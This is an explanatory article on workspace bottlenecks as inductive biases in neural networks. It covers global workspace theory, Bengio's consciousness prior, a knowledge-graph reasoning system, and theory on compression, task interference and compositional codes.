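# Workspace bottlenecks and the consciousness prior as inductive biases in machine learning

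## What are a global workspace, a bottleneck and an inductive bias?

In machine learning, a workspace bottleneck is a small shared memory through which the parts of a neural network exchange information. Each part can write a little into it, and all of them can read its contents. Some researchers expect networks with this bottleneck to reason better, and to handle situations absent from their training data better, than networks whose parts all read directly from one another. The name comes from global workspace theory, an account of human consciousness proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988. A closely related idea is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's "consciousness prior", the proposal that useful high-level knowledge can be stated using only a few variables at a time.

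### Inductive bias

Many rules can fit the same training examples but make different predictions about new cases, so a learning algorithm needs some basis other than the data for choosing between them. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) defines an inductive bias as whatever lets a learning algorithm prioritize one solution over another independently of the observed data. The bias may come from the network's architecture, a penalty added to the training objective, or the optimization algorithm.

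Convolution in image networks is a familiar example of an inductive bias. A convolutional layer slides a small filter, say three pixels by three, across the image and applies the same weights at every position. This builds in, before any training, the assumptions that nearby pixels are more relevant to each other than distant ones and that a pattern should be treated the same way wherever it appears. *Grid-to-Graph* (2021) argues that these assumptions are sensible because objects close together in the physical world are more likely to interact, and how they interact usually depends on their relative position and hardly at all on where they are in the frame.

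A fully connected layer, which links every unit to every other, makes almost no such assumption, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes its bias about relations as weak. It could in principle learn the same filter, but it would have to do so separately for each location, because an ear in the top left corner and an ear in the bottom right pass through different weights. Convolution saves weights and examples, but only when its assumptions hold. In a spreadsheet whose columns are in arbitrary order, neighbouring cells have no special connection, so the filter hinders learning.

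A workspace bottleneck is an inductive bias because it builds in the assumption that the parts of a good solution need to exchange only a little information at any one moment. The bottleneck leaves fewer bad solutions to search through if this assumption is true of the task, but otherwise it discards information the task needs.

### Global workspace theory

The brain carries out many operations in parallel, such as recognizing a face or tracking the body's position, but people are aware of very little of this at any moment. Baars proposed that specialists, each with its own narrow job, do this parallel work, and that their outputs compete for entry to a global workspace with very limited room. The workspace then broadcasts the winning content widely among the specialists. According to *Conscious Processing and the Global Neuronal Workspace Hypothesis* (Mashour, Roelfsema and colleagues, 2020),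 the central thesis is that perceptual content becomes conscious only when this wide broadcast occurs. The idea drew on computing from the beginning. *An Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) of Consciousness* recounts that Baars drew an analogy with "blackboard" systems, programs in which several specialist processes share information on a common board.

In *Global Workspace Dynamics*, Baars, Franklin and Ramsoy (2013) explain why a message is broadcast to everybody by comparing the broadcast to a fire alarm. Nobody can fully know in advance which responders a situation will call for, so the alarm goes to all of them and each interprets it according to local conditions.

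Two laboratory effects illustrate the competition for entry. In binocular rivalry, each eye sees a different picture, and the viewer's experience alternates between the two. In the attentional blink, two stimuli appear in quick succession, and a person who attends to the first fails to see the second. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, point out that the second stimulus does reach awareness when the person was not attending to the first, which suggests that the occupied workspace, not the eye, blocks it. Baars and his co-authors estimate that the workspace holds one to four unrelated items at a time, while Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998), in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks*, allow only one representation at a time.

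That 1998 paper turned the psychological theory into a model of neurons. Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, both neuroscientists, identified the workspace with a population of cells whose long fibres connect distant areas of the cortex, particularly at the front and in the parietal lobe. With Michel Kerszberg they simulated the Stroop task, in which a person sees a colour word printed in ink of another colour. In the simulated network, word units and colour units both connected directly to naming units, but the connections from colour units were weaker. These direct connections were enough to read the word aloud, or to name a colour with no word present, without the workspace. Naming the ink while ignoring the word required the workspace. The network first made a run of errors, then tried varying patterns of workspace activity for about 30 trials, and finally settled on one that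 amplified the colour signal and suppressed the word.

In this simulation, the workspace was useful when the existing specialists were not enough, but it was idle when a direct route already existed. Testing artificial workspaces only on routine tasks would therefore be a poor way to evaluate the idea in machine learning. The simulation was small, however, and its designers called it partial and incomplete.

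Dehaene and Changeux also proposed how content enters the workspace. In their models, a weak signal travels up from the senses and dies away. A stronger one crosses a threshold and sets off a self-sustaining loop of activity between some workspace neurons and specialists, while the other workspace neurons fall silent. This sudden, all-or-none entry is called ignition. Dehaene (2026) describes the standard demonstration in his lecture course *Qu'est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux*. Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene flashed a digit for 16 milliseconds and followed it, after a delay of between 16 and 100 milliseconds, with a mask that can make it invisible. Early brain activity grew steadily as the delay lengthened. A later wave, some 370 milliseconds after the digit, rose steeply once the delay passed a threshold, and so did the share of digits that people reported seeing.

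The evidence for ignition has since become more complicated. Based on other recordings, Dehaene himself now considers the all-or-none split only a first approximation, because an unseen stimulus can pass through nearly all the same processing steps as a seen one, but more weakly and for less time. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) posed a larger challenge in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which tested predictions that supporters of the two rival theories had fixed in advance. They recorded the brains of 256 people looking at clearly visible images. The workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when an image appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing. According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, supporters of the theory have since published their own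 interpretation of the data.

None of this is direct evidence for or against workspaces in machines. Ferrante and colleagues say that their study tests where and when the brain implements a workspace, and that the computational core of the theory is hard to test directly. The machine learning proposals borrow only that core. Its usefulness in an artificial network has to be tested separately, and a shared channel may help a network even if the brain has nothing like it.

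### Access and felt experience

The philosopher Ned Block distinguished two meanings of "consciousness". Access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Phenomenal consciousness is felt experience, such as what it is like to see red or have a toothache. Dehaene illustrates access consciousness with a driver who suddenly notices that the fuel light is on. She can now mention it, remember it, work out how far she can still go and change her route. The car's electronics also register the low fuel, but in a machine built from separate special-purpose programs, one program may have information that the others never receive.

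Researchers dispute how the two senses relate. Dehaene holds that global availability is what people experience as a conscious state, while Block and others think there can be experience without access. The machine learning proposals do not depend on who is right. In *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence*, Juliani, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2022) explicitly limit the connection they draw between consciousness and intelligence to access consciousness, because that is the sense that gives consciousness a function. If a network solves more puzzles after its designers add a workspace, that is evidence about the value of sharing information, but not about whether the network has felt experience.

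### Attention and new combinations

Psychologists use "attention" for the processes that select some contents out of the many available. In neural networks the word refers to a particular calculation, and it selects less strictly than the name suggests. Take the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, which keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each position in a text. From each vector the network computes three more. The query describes what kind of information would be useful at this position. The key describes what kind of information the position has to offer, and the value is the information itself. The network compares the query at position *i* with the key at every position *j* and obtains a score,

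score(*i*, *j*) = (query *i* · key *j*) / √*d*,

where the dot stands for multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up, and *d* is their length. It converts the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position *i* then receives the average of all the values under those weights. In the sentence "The dogs that chased the cat were tired", the query at "were" might match the key at "dogs" far better than the key at "cat", so that most of what arrives there comes from "dogs". A little still comes from everywhere else.

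In this standard form, called pairwise attention, every element can draw directly on every other. *Relational inductive biases on attention mechanisms* (2025) classes attention layers as graph networks, which pass messages along the links of a graph. A mask can block some of these links. Without one, all the elements are linked, and the layer builds in few assumptions about which elements matter to one another. A text of 1,000 positions then requires a million comparisons per attention calculation, and a text of 2,000 requires four million. If the elements exchange information only through a workspace of fixed size, the number of comparisons grows in proportion to the length of the text, but any information that does not fit into the workspace is lost.

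Proponents of the narrower channel most often hope that it will produce systematic generalization, the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose a network learns to carry out the commands "walk", "walk twice", "look", "look twice" and "jump", but "jump twice" is not in its training data. Anyone who understands "jump" and "twice" will jump two times, but if the network learned each command as a whole, nothing it learned leads it to do the same. The hope has a precedent in the theory of consciousness. In *Towards a cognitive neuroscience of consciousness* (2001), Dehaene and Lionel Naccache included novel combinations of operations among the tasks that require consciousness.

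### What "bottleneck" can mean

A bottleneck is a channel between parts of a system that carries less information than those parts hold. Discussions of workspaces often use the word for three features without separating them: the channel admits only a few items (selection), holds little at once (low capacity), and sends the same message to every part that reads from it (broadcast). Baars's theory combines all three. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat entry to the workspace and broadcast from it as separate functions, and explain that selection is necessary because storage is limited.

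In an artificial network, selection, broadcast and limited capacity are easy to separate. If each specialist reads only from its three best-matching neighbours, the network has selection without broadcast. Each specialist receives little, but they may all receive different things, so together they can move nearly everything the network contains. Compressing the network's whole state into one short vector limits capacity without selecting a few items, because every part contributes to the vector. A shared memory as large as the network itself would provide broadcast without limiting capacity. Workspaces usually consist of slots that each hold one vector, so their capacity depends on the length of the vectors as well as the number of slots, and four long vectors can hold more than eight short ones.

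These distinctions matter because the features need not all be beneficial. Baars and colleagues suggest that the small capacity of consciousness may be the "biological price to pay for global access", and they concede that nobody has yet explained satisfactorily what the limit is for. On that view, broadcast is the useful feature and the small capacity is a drawback. An artificial network doesn't have the biological constraint, whatever it is, so it might do best with a large workspace. Many of the machine learning proposals are based on the opposite idea, that the small capacity itself improves what the network learns. An experiment that replaces pairwise attention with a small shared workspace changes selection, capacity and broadcast together, so a better score will not show which change was responsible.

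### When a bottleneck pays its way

A bottleneck is worthwhile if its gain over a matched baseline justifies the computation it uses and the information it discards. A matched baseline is a comparison model without the bottleneck but with equal amounts of several resources.

Adding a workspace usually means adding parameters, the adjustable weights of the network, and larger networks tend to do better whatever the extra weights are for. The baseline should therefore have as many parameters and learn from the same data. It should also use as much computation, since even a small network can use a lot of computation by applying the same weights repeatedly. Another test is to compare how many examples each network needs to reach a given score. Juliani and colleagues adopt a definition of intelligence from the AI researcher François Chollet that resembles this test. If two agents are equally skilled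 at a new task, the more intelligent one is the one that needed less experience, less prior knowledge and less built-in structure. An inductive bias is built-in structure, so it counts against a network under this definition. A workspace fitted to one family of puzzles may do better on those puzzles but reveal little about learning in general.

Performance on inputs unlike the training data should be tested separately. With enough examples, a flexible network can often learn what an inductive bias would have supplied, so models with and without the bias may score the same on familiar data but very differently on "jump twice". A bottleneck can also lower the score on familiar inputs while raising it on unfamiliar ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the system is for.

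The answer affects what internal structure we should expect future AI systems to have. Training and running large networks is expensive, so developers have strong reasons to prefer designs that achieve the same result for less money. If a workspace bottleneck does this, developers have a reason to adopt workspace-like structure even if they have no interest in consciousness. If it does not, such structure may still appear for other reasons, but the pressure to cut costs is no reason to expect it.

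## What does the consciousness prior propose?

Bengio (2017), in *The Consciousness Prior*, proposed the prior, or inductive bias, that a true and useful statement about the world usually involves only a few high-level concepts, the kind people have words for. He draws on global workspace theory and uses the term "conscious processing" for whatever people can report in language, such as the steps of a plan or an argument. The paper describes a possible learning system in a few equations, and a December 2019 revision adds a probabilistic account. Neither version reports any experiments.

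### From observation to thought

At each time step *t* the system receives an observation *s*ₜ, such as a camera image. A network *F* combines it with what the system already represents:

*h*ₜ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *h*ₜ₋₁).

The result, *h*ₜ, is the representation state, which Bengio also calls the unconscious state. It is very large and contains everything that the system could attend to. A second network, *C*, uses attention to pick a few elements out of it:

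*c*ₜ = *C*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋₁, *z*ₜ).

Here *c*ₜ is the conscious state, or the current thought. It depends partly on the previous thought, *c*ₜ₋₁, so one thought can lead to another. *z*ₜ is random noise, which allows the same situation to prompt different thoughts when the system explores plans or imagines what might happen. The 2019 revision also gives *C* access to a memory that can store some of the system's thoughts.

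Suppose a robot is watching a pile of blocks near the edge of a table. Its *h*ₜ might contain the position, colour and texture of every block, as well as the lighting and the rest of the room. Its *c*ₜ might contain only the facts that the pile is leaning and that the edge is close. These facts are enough to predict that the blocks will end up on the floor. Predicting the future camera image pixel by pixel would be much harder, because the blocks could land in many ways. Bengio uses a similar example and expects the prior to be most useful in cases like this, where some aspect of the future is easy to predict and has a large effect on what happens next.

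The robot can select the tilt of the pile only if *h*ₜ represents tilt in a form that it can separate from everything else. If the same numbers mix tilt with colour and lighting, selecting a few of them will not isolate tilt. Bengio therefore hopes that limiting the size of *c*ₜ will also improve *h*ₜ, since training would favour representations whose elements are useful a few at a time. He calls such a representation disentangled. Many other researchers use that word to mean that the elements are statistically independent, but Bengio does not, since separate concepts such as "knife" and "fork" often turn up together.

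### Checking a thought and putting it into words

A thought can be a prediction, so the system needs a way to check it later. Bengio suggests a verifier network, *V*(*h*ₜ, *c*ₜ₋ₖ), which compares a thought from *k* steps ago, *c*ₜ₋ₖ, with the system's current representation, *h*ₜ. It outputs a single number, such as the estimated probability that the earlier thought was true. If the robot thought "the pile will fall" and *h*ₜ now shows blocks on the floor, the number should be high.

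To make this comparison, the system must identify what the old thought was about. Bengio proposes that each selected element carry a key as well as a value, as in transformer attention. The key acts like the name of a variable. Without it, the system might fail to connect the prediction "upright" with the observation "fallen", and so not learn from the error. A key can also indicate an element's type. A computation that takes a physical object as input could then accept any object, including one it had never received before. Bengio considers this important for systematic generalization.

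Another network turns thoughts into words by computing an utterance *u*ₜ = *U*(*c*ₜ, *u*ₜ₋₁). Bengio expects this translation to be fairly simple, although it loses some information. The link between thoughts and words could also help in training. If a teacher says "the pile is leaning" while the robot watches, matching the robot's thought to the sentence pushes its representation towards concepts that have words. But Bengio recommends starting with small experiments without language. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether the system had discovered its concepts because of the prior or had learned them from the text.

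### What should train the attention?

The system can use the elements *B* that attention selects from the current state to predict some elements *A* of a later state. Training can adjust the networks to raise log *P*(*A* | *B*), the log of the probability that the system gives to what actually happens. This improves both the predictor and *F*, the network that produced the representation, because the error signal passes back into *F*.

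But training the system only for predictive accuracy cannot teach it which *A* and *B* to choose. A robot trained this way could keep predicting that the wall will still be white in a minute. It would almost always be right and would never need to think about the blocks.

The consciousness prior limits how many elements enter a thought but does not determine which ones should. Bengio mentions two possible remedies and leaves the problem open. The first is to reward the system for choosing a wide variety of pairs, but varied predictions can still be trivial, such as that the floor and the ceiling will not change colour. The second is to train the attention using the rewards that the agent earns by acting on its thoughts. This would discourage useless thoughts, but the concepts it learned might suit only the task that supplied the reward. Bengio would prefer to test the prior without a set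 task, using a reward for finding out how the environment works, but somebody would still have to define that reward.

### The sparse factor graph

The equations above describe how a system might think, and the 2019 revision adds a claim about what it should believe. *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (Goyal and Bengio, 2020) develops that claim at greater length, proposing that a sparse factor graph can represent the joint distribution between high-level concepts.

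A joint distribution assigns a probability to every possible combination of values of a set of variables. A factor graph writes this distribution as a product:

*P*(*S*) = (1/*Z*) × *f*₁(*S*₁) × *f*₂(*S*₂) × … × *f*ₘ(*S*ₘ).

*S* is the set of all variables, and each *S*ⱼ is a subset of it. The factor *f*ⱼ depends only on the variables in its subset and returns a larger number for more plausible combinations. Dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. The graph is sparse if every subset is small, though one variable may belong to many subsets. Bengio adds that most factors should be strong, meaning that knowing some of a factor's variables lets one predict the others confidently. A factor that barely changes any probabilities isn't worth including.

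Goyal and Bengio illustrate this with the sentence "If I drop the ball, it will fall on the ground", which mentions very few variables but makes a strong prediction about where the ball will be. By contrast, knowing the values of three pixels in a photograph rarely lets anyone predict a fourth with much confidence. The sparsity is therefore supposed to hold only after the learner has found the right variables.

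A small calculation shows how much this assumption can save. Take ten houses along a street, each of which either has power or doesn't. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A full table needs 1,023 free numbers, because the last probability follows from the others. Now suppose that the only direct dependencies are between next-door neighbours. Nine factors then cover the street, each with a table of four entries, which makes 36 entries in all. (Some of these are redundant, and 19 free numbers would be enough.)

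If each table contains a 9 for two neighbours in the same state and a 1 for two in different states, each pair of neighbours matches 90% of the time, and the probability that all ten houses have power is about 19%. It would be about 0.1% if the houses were independent and equally likely to be on or off. The houses at the two ends share no factor, but they match about 57% of the time because the dependence passes along the chain.

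All nine factors in this example use the same table, so four entries describe the whole street, and an eleventh house would need no new entries. Goyal and Bengio treat this reuse as a separate assumption. They want general rules such as "if X is a human and X is hungry, then X looks for food", which a system can apply even to people it has never encountered.

Some dependencies cannot be written in this form. Suppose the number of houses with power is always even, and all 512 combinations that satisfy this rule are equally likely. The states of any nine houses determine the tenth, but the states of any eight give no information about either of the other two on its own. No product of smaller factors can express the rule. To rule out an odd combination, at least one factor must be zero for it. If that factor leaves out a house, switching that house's power makes the total even but leaves the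 factor at zero, so the product rules out a combination that should be allowed. The rule therefore needs a single factor that covers all ten houses, with 1,024 entries.

Adding variables avoids this problem. One new variable records whether the count so far is odd or even after two houses, another after three, and so on up to nine. Each factor then links only the previous tally, the next house and the new tally. Eight such factors and a final check on the tenth house need 68 entries in total. A person walking down the street would do it the same way, keeping track only of whether the count so far is odd or even. Goyal and Bengio similarly observe that people coin new words for changes they cannot explain briefly with the old ones.

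This makes the prior more widely applicable but also harder to test. With enough extra variables, any joint distribution over a finite set of yes-or-no facts can be broken into small factors. The assumption has content only if the number of variables stays manageable and the same variables are useful for many purposes.

Goyal and Bengio connect the factor graph to the global workspace through the size of working memory. If each factor links only a few variables, a reasoner needs to bring only those few together at each step, so a small working memory is enough. They suggest that evolution may have enforced the graph's sparsity by keeping working memory small. They offer no direct evidence for this, and the limit may instead come from something else, such as the biological trade-off that Baars and colleagues suspect. In that case, the limit would restrict what people can think about at once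 without being evidence that the world is simple.

Sparsity also does not explain the broadcast. To update a belief about the third house on the street, a system needs to consult only its beliefs about the second and the fourth. It could update many such beliefs in parallel through local connections, so broadcasting each one to all the others would be wasteful. Goyal and Bengio recommend direct links between neighbouring modules and reserve the workspace for modules that are far apart. The case for broadcast therefore still depends on the fire-alarm argument of Baars and colleagues.

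### Claims about the world, language and learning

The proposal contains claims of different kinds, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for another.

The prior's claim about the world is that each strong dependency between high-level concepts involves only a few concepts. Bengio has stated this claim with varying strength. In the abstract of a December 2019 talk (SlidesLive, 2019), he claims only that a sparse factor graph can approximately capture "many" of these dependencies. Goyal and Bengio also restrict the claim to knowledge that people can put into words, so the prior need not apply to skills like riding a bicycle, which most people can do but not explain.

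The claims about language are that a sentence relates only a few concepts and that thoughts translate easily into sentences. The first is true of most sentences, and Goyal and Bengio treat it as evidence that the world is sparse. It is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who can hold only a few things in mind will produce such sentences whatever the world is like, and will have trouble noticing or describing any regularity that involves thirty variables. The second claim is partly true by definition, because Bengio identifies conscious processing by what people can report.

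The claim about learning, which matters most to engineers, is that a system with small thoughts will discover better concepts, need fewer examples and cope better with unfamiliar situations. This could be false even if the world is sparse. The attention mechanism might settle on trivial predictions, or the benefit might fade as the dataset grows, a possibility that Goyal and Bengio accept when they call built-in assumptions "training data in disguise".

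### Neural Consciousness Flow

Some researchers have used the prior in planning agents. In *Neural Consciousness Flow*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2019) used it to fill in missing facts in a knowledge graph, a large collection of facts in the form (head, relation, tail). The system receives a head and a relation and has to name the tail. In one test query, the head is the American football player Michael Turner, the relation is the team he plays for, and the tail is the Falcons.

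The system keeps Bengio's division between a large state and a small one but replaces his recurrent networks with graph networks, which pass messages along the links between entities. One network, corresponding to *h*ₜ, runs over the whole graph without taking the query as input and produces a general description of every entity. A second network, corresponding to *c*ₜ, works only on a small part of the graph that it selects for the query.

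Attention makes the selection step by step. It begins entirely on the head entity and spreads along links to neighbouring entities. In most of the experiments, the system keeps only the 20 entities with the most attention at each step and spreads attention onward from those. After six or eight steps, each entity's share of attention serves as the probability that it is the answer. For Michael Turner, the attention passes through the Georgia Dome, which is listed as the home stadium of both Turner and the Falcons.

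The usual measure for this task is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. A system scores 1 on a query if it ranks the right answer first, 1/2 if second, and 1/3 if third, and the MRR is the average over all queries, given here as a percentage. The main competing methods are embedding models, which learn a vector for every entity and relation and use these vectors to score a possible fact directly, without following a chain of links. The table compares Neural Consciousness Flow with two of them, RotatE and ComplEx-N3. The second column gives the share of test queries in which some other known fact already links the head to the tail.

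| Dataset | Already linked | Neural Consciousness Flow, MRR | Embedding model, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237 | 0% | 36.9 | 37 (ComplEx-N3) |
| WN18RR | 35% | 48.2 | 48 (ComplEx-N3) |
| YAGO3-10 | 56% | 55.3 | 58 (ComplEx-N3) |
| FB15K | 81% | 76.4 | 79.7 (RotatE) |
| WN18 | 94% | 92.8 | 94.9 (RotatE) |

Xu and colleagues first reported a clear win over RotatE, which scored 33.8 on FB15K-237 and 47.6 on WN18RR, but they left ComplEx-N3 out of the comparison. They then renamed their system and published it again in *Dynamically Pruned Message Passing Networks for Large-Scale Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xu, Feng and colleagues, 2019). That paper gives the system identical scores on both datasets and adds ComplEx-N3, which roughly ties with it on MRR. ComplEx-N3 places the right answer in the top ten more often, by 56% to 53.0% on FB15K-237 and by 57% to 55.8% on WN18RR.

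The system does relatively better when few direct links are available and it has to combine several facts. This resembles the Stroop simulation by Dehaene and colleagues, in which the workspace was useful only when no direct route was sufficient. However, five datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence for this pattern. Xu and colleagues also copied their competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of rerunning the models, so the baselines are not matched. On FB15K-237, part of the score comes from a training choice unrelated to the bottleneck. Xu and colleagues hid all direct links between the head and tail of each training question, which they say improved the share of correct first answers by about 2%.

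The experiments partly test the bottleneck itself. Results improved when the researchers let attention spread from more entities at each step, and they stopped widening it because the graphics card ran out of memory. The narrow selection saved computation, but nothing suggests that it improved the answers. Training was still slow, although one pass through the data was enough. That pass took about 26 hours for FB15K-237 and 185 hours for YAGO3-10. Xu and colleagues warn that the software of the time handled such irregular, sparse calculations poorly, and that the overhead could cancel the benefit.

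The task also leaves out the hardest parts of Bengio's proposal. A knowledge graph already consists of named concepts linked in pairs, so the system did not have to discover any concepts. Every training question came with a correct answer, which gave the attention a target and avoided the problem Bengio left open. The system has no verifier and no network that turns thoughts into sentences. It also has no broadcast in Baars's sense, because the selected entities influence one another but send nothing back to the network that covers the whole graph.

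## Why might a narrow shared channel help a network learn?

Bengio expects a system with small thoughts to find better concepts and learn from fewer examples, but he only sketches how a narrow channel would help. Learning theory, psychology and engineering offer more detailed explanations. In some, the narrowness itself improves learning, while in others the network learns well for a different reason and a limit on how much it can handle at once is a side effect. A designer has reason to build in a limit only if the limit itself improves learning.

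### Compression

A network that memorizes its training examples can score perfectly on them but badly on new ones. The generalization gap is the network's average error on new examples minus its average error on the training examples. A narrow layer might shrink this gap by forcing the network to discard details that are irrelevant to the answer.

*How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of this. It splits a network at some layer. The part up to that layer, called the encoder, turns an input *X* into a representation *Z*, and the rest computes an answer from *Z*. If *Y* is the correct answer, *I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) is the number of bits *Z* carries about *X* beyond what *Y* reveals. If the task is to tell photographs of cats from photographs of dogs, a *Z* that records only the species carries no extra bits, while one that also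 records the colour of a sofa in the background carries a few.

If the encoder was fixed without using the training examples, then with high probability the gap is at most about

√( (*I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) + 1) / *n* ),

where *n* is the number of training examples and the formula leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. Cutting the surplus from 40 bits to 10 roughly halves this limit, which is also what four times as many examples would do.

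Most networks learn the encoder from the same examples, and then the formula fails. Imagine an encoder that outputs a single bit for each photograph. If the photograph was in the training set, the bit is the correct label, and otherwise it is an arbitrary guess. *Z* never carries more than one bit, yet the network gets every training photograph right and about half of the new ones wrong. Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues had already used a counterexample to refute an earlier conjecture that ignored this problem. Kawaguchi and colleagues deal with it by adding a term:

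√( (*I*(*X*;*Z*|*Y*) + *I*(*φ*;*S*) + 1) / *n* ).

Here *φ* is the encoder, *S* is the training set, and *I*(*φ*;*S*) is the information the encoder contains about the particular examples in *S*. This term is very large for the encoder that looks up labels. Narrowing the layer reduces the surplus bits in *Z* but does not necessarily reduce what the encoder has memorized.

The theorem assumes that the error on any one example has a maximum, that the set of possible inputs is finite, and that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The paper also extends the result to infinite sets of inputs. The last assumption matters most for workspaces. "Jump twice" is deliberately left out of the training data, so the theorem gives no guarantee of systematic generalization. A small gap also doesn't mean that a network is good. A network that ignores its input has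 no gap because it performs equally badly on training and test examples.

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, varying the architecture and training settings. The surplus information in the most compressed layer correlated at 0.71 with the generalization gap, and adding the memorization term raised the correlation to about 0.85. In rank correlation, the surplus averaged over all layers did almost as well on its own as the combined measure (0.85 against 0.86). They did not insert a bottleneck into any of the networks, so these correlations do not show that inserting one would have helped. They call compression one way to control the gap, but "not the only or necessary way".

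The theorem also fits workspace networks badly because it requires everything that affects the answer to pass through *Z*. The specialists in these networks usually keep their own states as well as reading the workspace, so a memorized detail can reach the output from one specialist without entering the workspace. For the theorem to apply to such a network, *Z* has to include the specialists' states, and shrinking the workspace then hardly changes the bound.

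### Shared representations and interference

Ravi, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask*, describe a simulated drone that receives a GPS position and a camera image, and can report either a location or a type of object. Either input can be used for either report, which gives four tasks. The drone's network could use one code for GPS positions and another for images, and share each code between both kinds of report. What it learned about images while locating objects would then help it identify them, so it would learn quickly.

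The drone's answers interfere with one another when it tries to locate a GPS position and name the object in the camera image at the same time. Both codes feed both outputs, so the GPS code also pushes the network towards naming the object expected at that position, and the image code pushes it towards reporting where the object is in the picture. The network ends up doing all four tasks at once. A separate code for each task avoids the interference, but then learning one task doesn't help with the others. Training on one task at a time tends to produce shared codes, while training on several at once tends to separate them.

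Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, use this trade-off to explain why people can walk and talk together but cannot do a calculation while planning a grocery list. They argue that the brain's control system makes tasks take turns because the tasks share representations and would otherwise interfere. Psychologists have often compared the control system to a computer with one processor, which can run only one job at a time, but Musslick and Cohen think it has no such built-in limit.

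When people respond to two stimuli in quick succession, the second response gets slower as the interval between the stimuli gets shorter. Practicing both tasks together can reduce this delay and sometimes remove it, which is surprising if the delay comes from a fixed central channel. Defenders of the channel reply that practice merges the two tasks into one larger task, which passes through in a single step. But the improvement can carry over to similar tasks, and Musslick and Cohen argue that a merged task would not explain this. In their account, practice gives the two tasks separate representations.

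Taking turns is slower, so faster learning has to make up for the delay. Sagiv, Musslick and colleagues (2020), in *Efficiency of learning vs. processing*, modelled an ideal learner that chooses between shared and separate representations to maximize its expected reward. Over a wide range of settings, it chose to learn faster with shared representations, even though separate ones would eventually have allowed more multitasking. Ravi and colleagues modelled the penalty for taking turns by dividing the reward for each task by 1 + *c*, so the reward is unchanged at *c* = 0 and halved at *c* = 1. The larger the penalty, the stronger the case for separate representations.

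A workspace could make tasks take turns by letting only one use the shared codes at a time. This is a reason for selection but not for low capacity, since the selected task could still bring in any amount of information. If a network only ever receives one task at a time, there is no interference for the workspace to prevent.

### Compositional codes

Similar interference can arise within a single task. In *No Coincidence, George*, Frankland, Webb and colleagues study compositional codes, which represent an object through its separate features. With 256 colours and 256 positions, a compositional code needs 512 elements, one for each colour and one for each position. A code with a separate element for every combination would need 65,536. The compositional code can also represent new combinations, which systematic generalization requires. But if a network activates "red", "green", "square"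 and "triangle" together, those activations don't record which shape was red.

Tying each object's features together solves only part of the problem, because useful codes also resemble one another. If "orange" has a code similar to "red", a system that has learned that red berries are poisonous can treat orange ones as possibly poisonous too, but it may also confuse the two colours. Frankland and colleagues simulated a world of 65,536 objects in which each object's colour and position were already joined, and varied how far the similarity between neighbouring codes extended.

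The system took two tests. For generalization, it had to decide which of two objects was closer to a new value, and it did best when similarity between codes extended a moderate distance. For identification, it received one feature of an object in a set and had to report the other. Here any similarity lowered performance, especially in larger sets. With almost no similarity, the system could tell 256 objects apart, which takes 8 bits. As similarity spread, its performance fell to at most about 3 bits, enough to distinguish eight objects, however large the set was.

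Nurisso, Fernando and colleagues (2025), in *Bound by semanticity*, derived this trade-off mathematically for a simpler system, which treats two items as alike if they lie within a certain distance of each other and as unrelated if they don't. Let *b* be the share of all possible items that lie within that distance of a given item. If the items are spread evenly, the probability of choosing the closer of two items to a new one is

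*p*(generalize) = 1/2 + *b* − *b*²,

and the probability of recognizing which of the two has just reappeared is

*p*(identify) = 1 − *b*/2.

When *b* is close to zero, identification is perfect and generalization succeeds half the time. Generalization is best at *b* = 1/2, where both probabilities are 75%. If *b* stays at 1/2, identification drops to 47% when the number of items rises from two to four, and to 25% with eight. Beyond eight items, it falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of items.

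The trade-off depends on imprecision. When Frankland and colleagues removed all noise from their model, sharply separated codes performed best on both tests. But very little noise is enough to bring the trade-off back. An earlier version of their simulation produced it with no deliberate noise, because the computer's rounding of decimals introduced small errors.

They also cite tests of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, by Campbell, Rane and colleagues, links these models' failures to difficulty keeping track of which features belong together. Frankland and colleagues report that models of the GPT-4V generation were as limited as people are when they have to take in several objects at a glance. Models of that size have enough storage, so the codes they learned are a plausible cause of the limits, though the tests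 do not rule out others.

If this account is right, good codes produce the limit, so giving a network with poor codes room for only four items would reproduce the limit without its cause. Interference between tasks is also a side effect of something useful, since sharing speeds up learning but means the tasks must be done one at a time. The compression argument is different because the loss of information itself improves learning.

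Frankland and colleagues suggest one way a limit could help. They argue that a system comes under pressure to use compositional codes when it has few resources for representing the world or little time to learn. This would support limiting the length of vectors more than limiting the number of slots, because the scarce resource is the length of the code. The argument resembles Bengio's hope that a small conscious state will improve the large unconscious one. But the models Frankland and colleagues use start with structured codes, so they do not test whether a bottleneck would make a network learn them.

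### A common format

One engineering argument for a shared channel is that it can reduce the number of translators needed between modules. Suppose ten modules each represent information in their own format, and each translator converts one format into another in one direction. Letting every module send directly to every other takes 10 × 9 = 90 translators. If each module instead translates into and out of one shared format, 20 are enough. In general, *N* modules need *N*(*N* − 1) direct translators, or 2*N* with a shared format. The shared format needs more translators for two modules, the same number for three, and fewer for four or more. The saving grows quickly, since an eleventh module would need 20 new direct translators but only two to and from the shared format.

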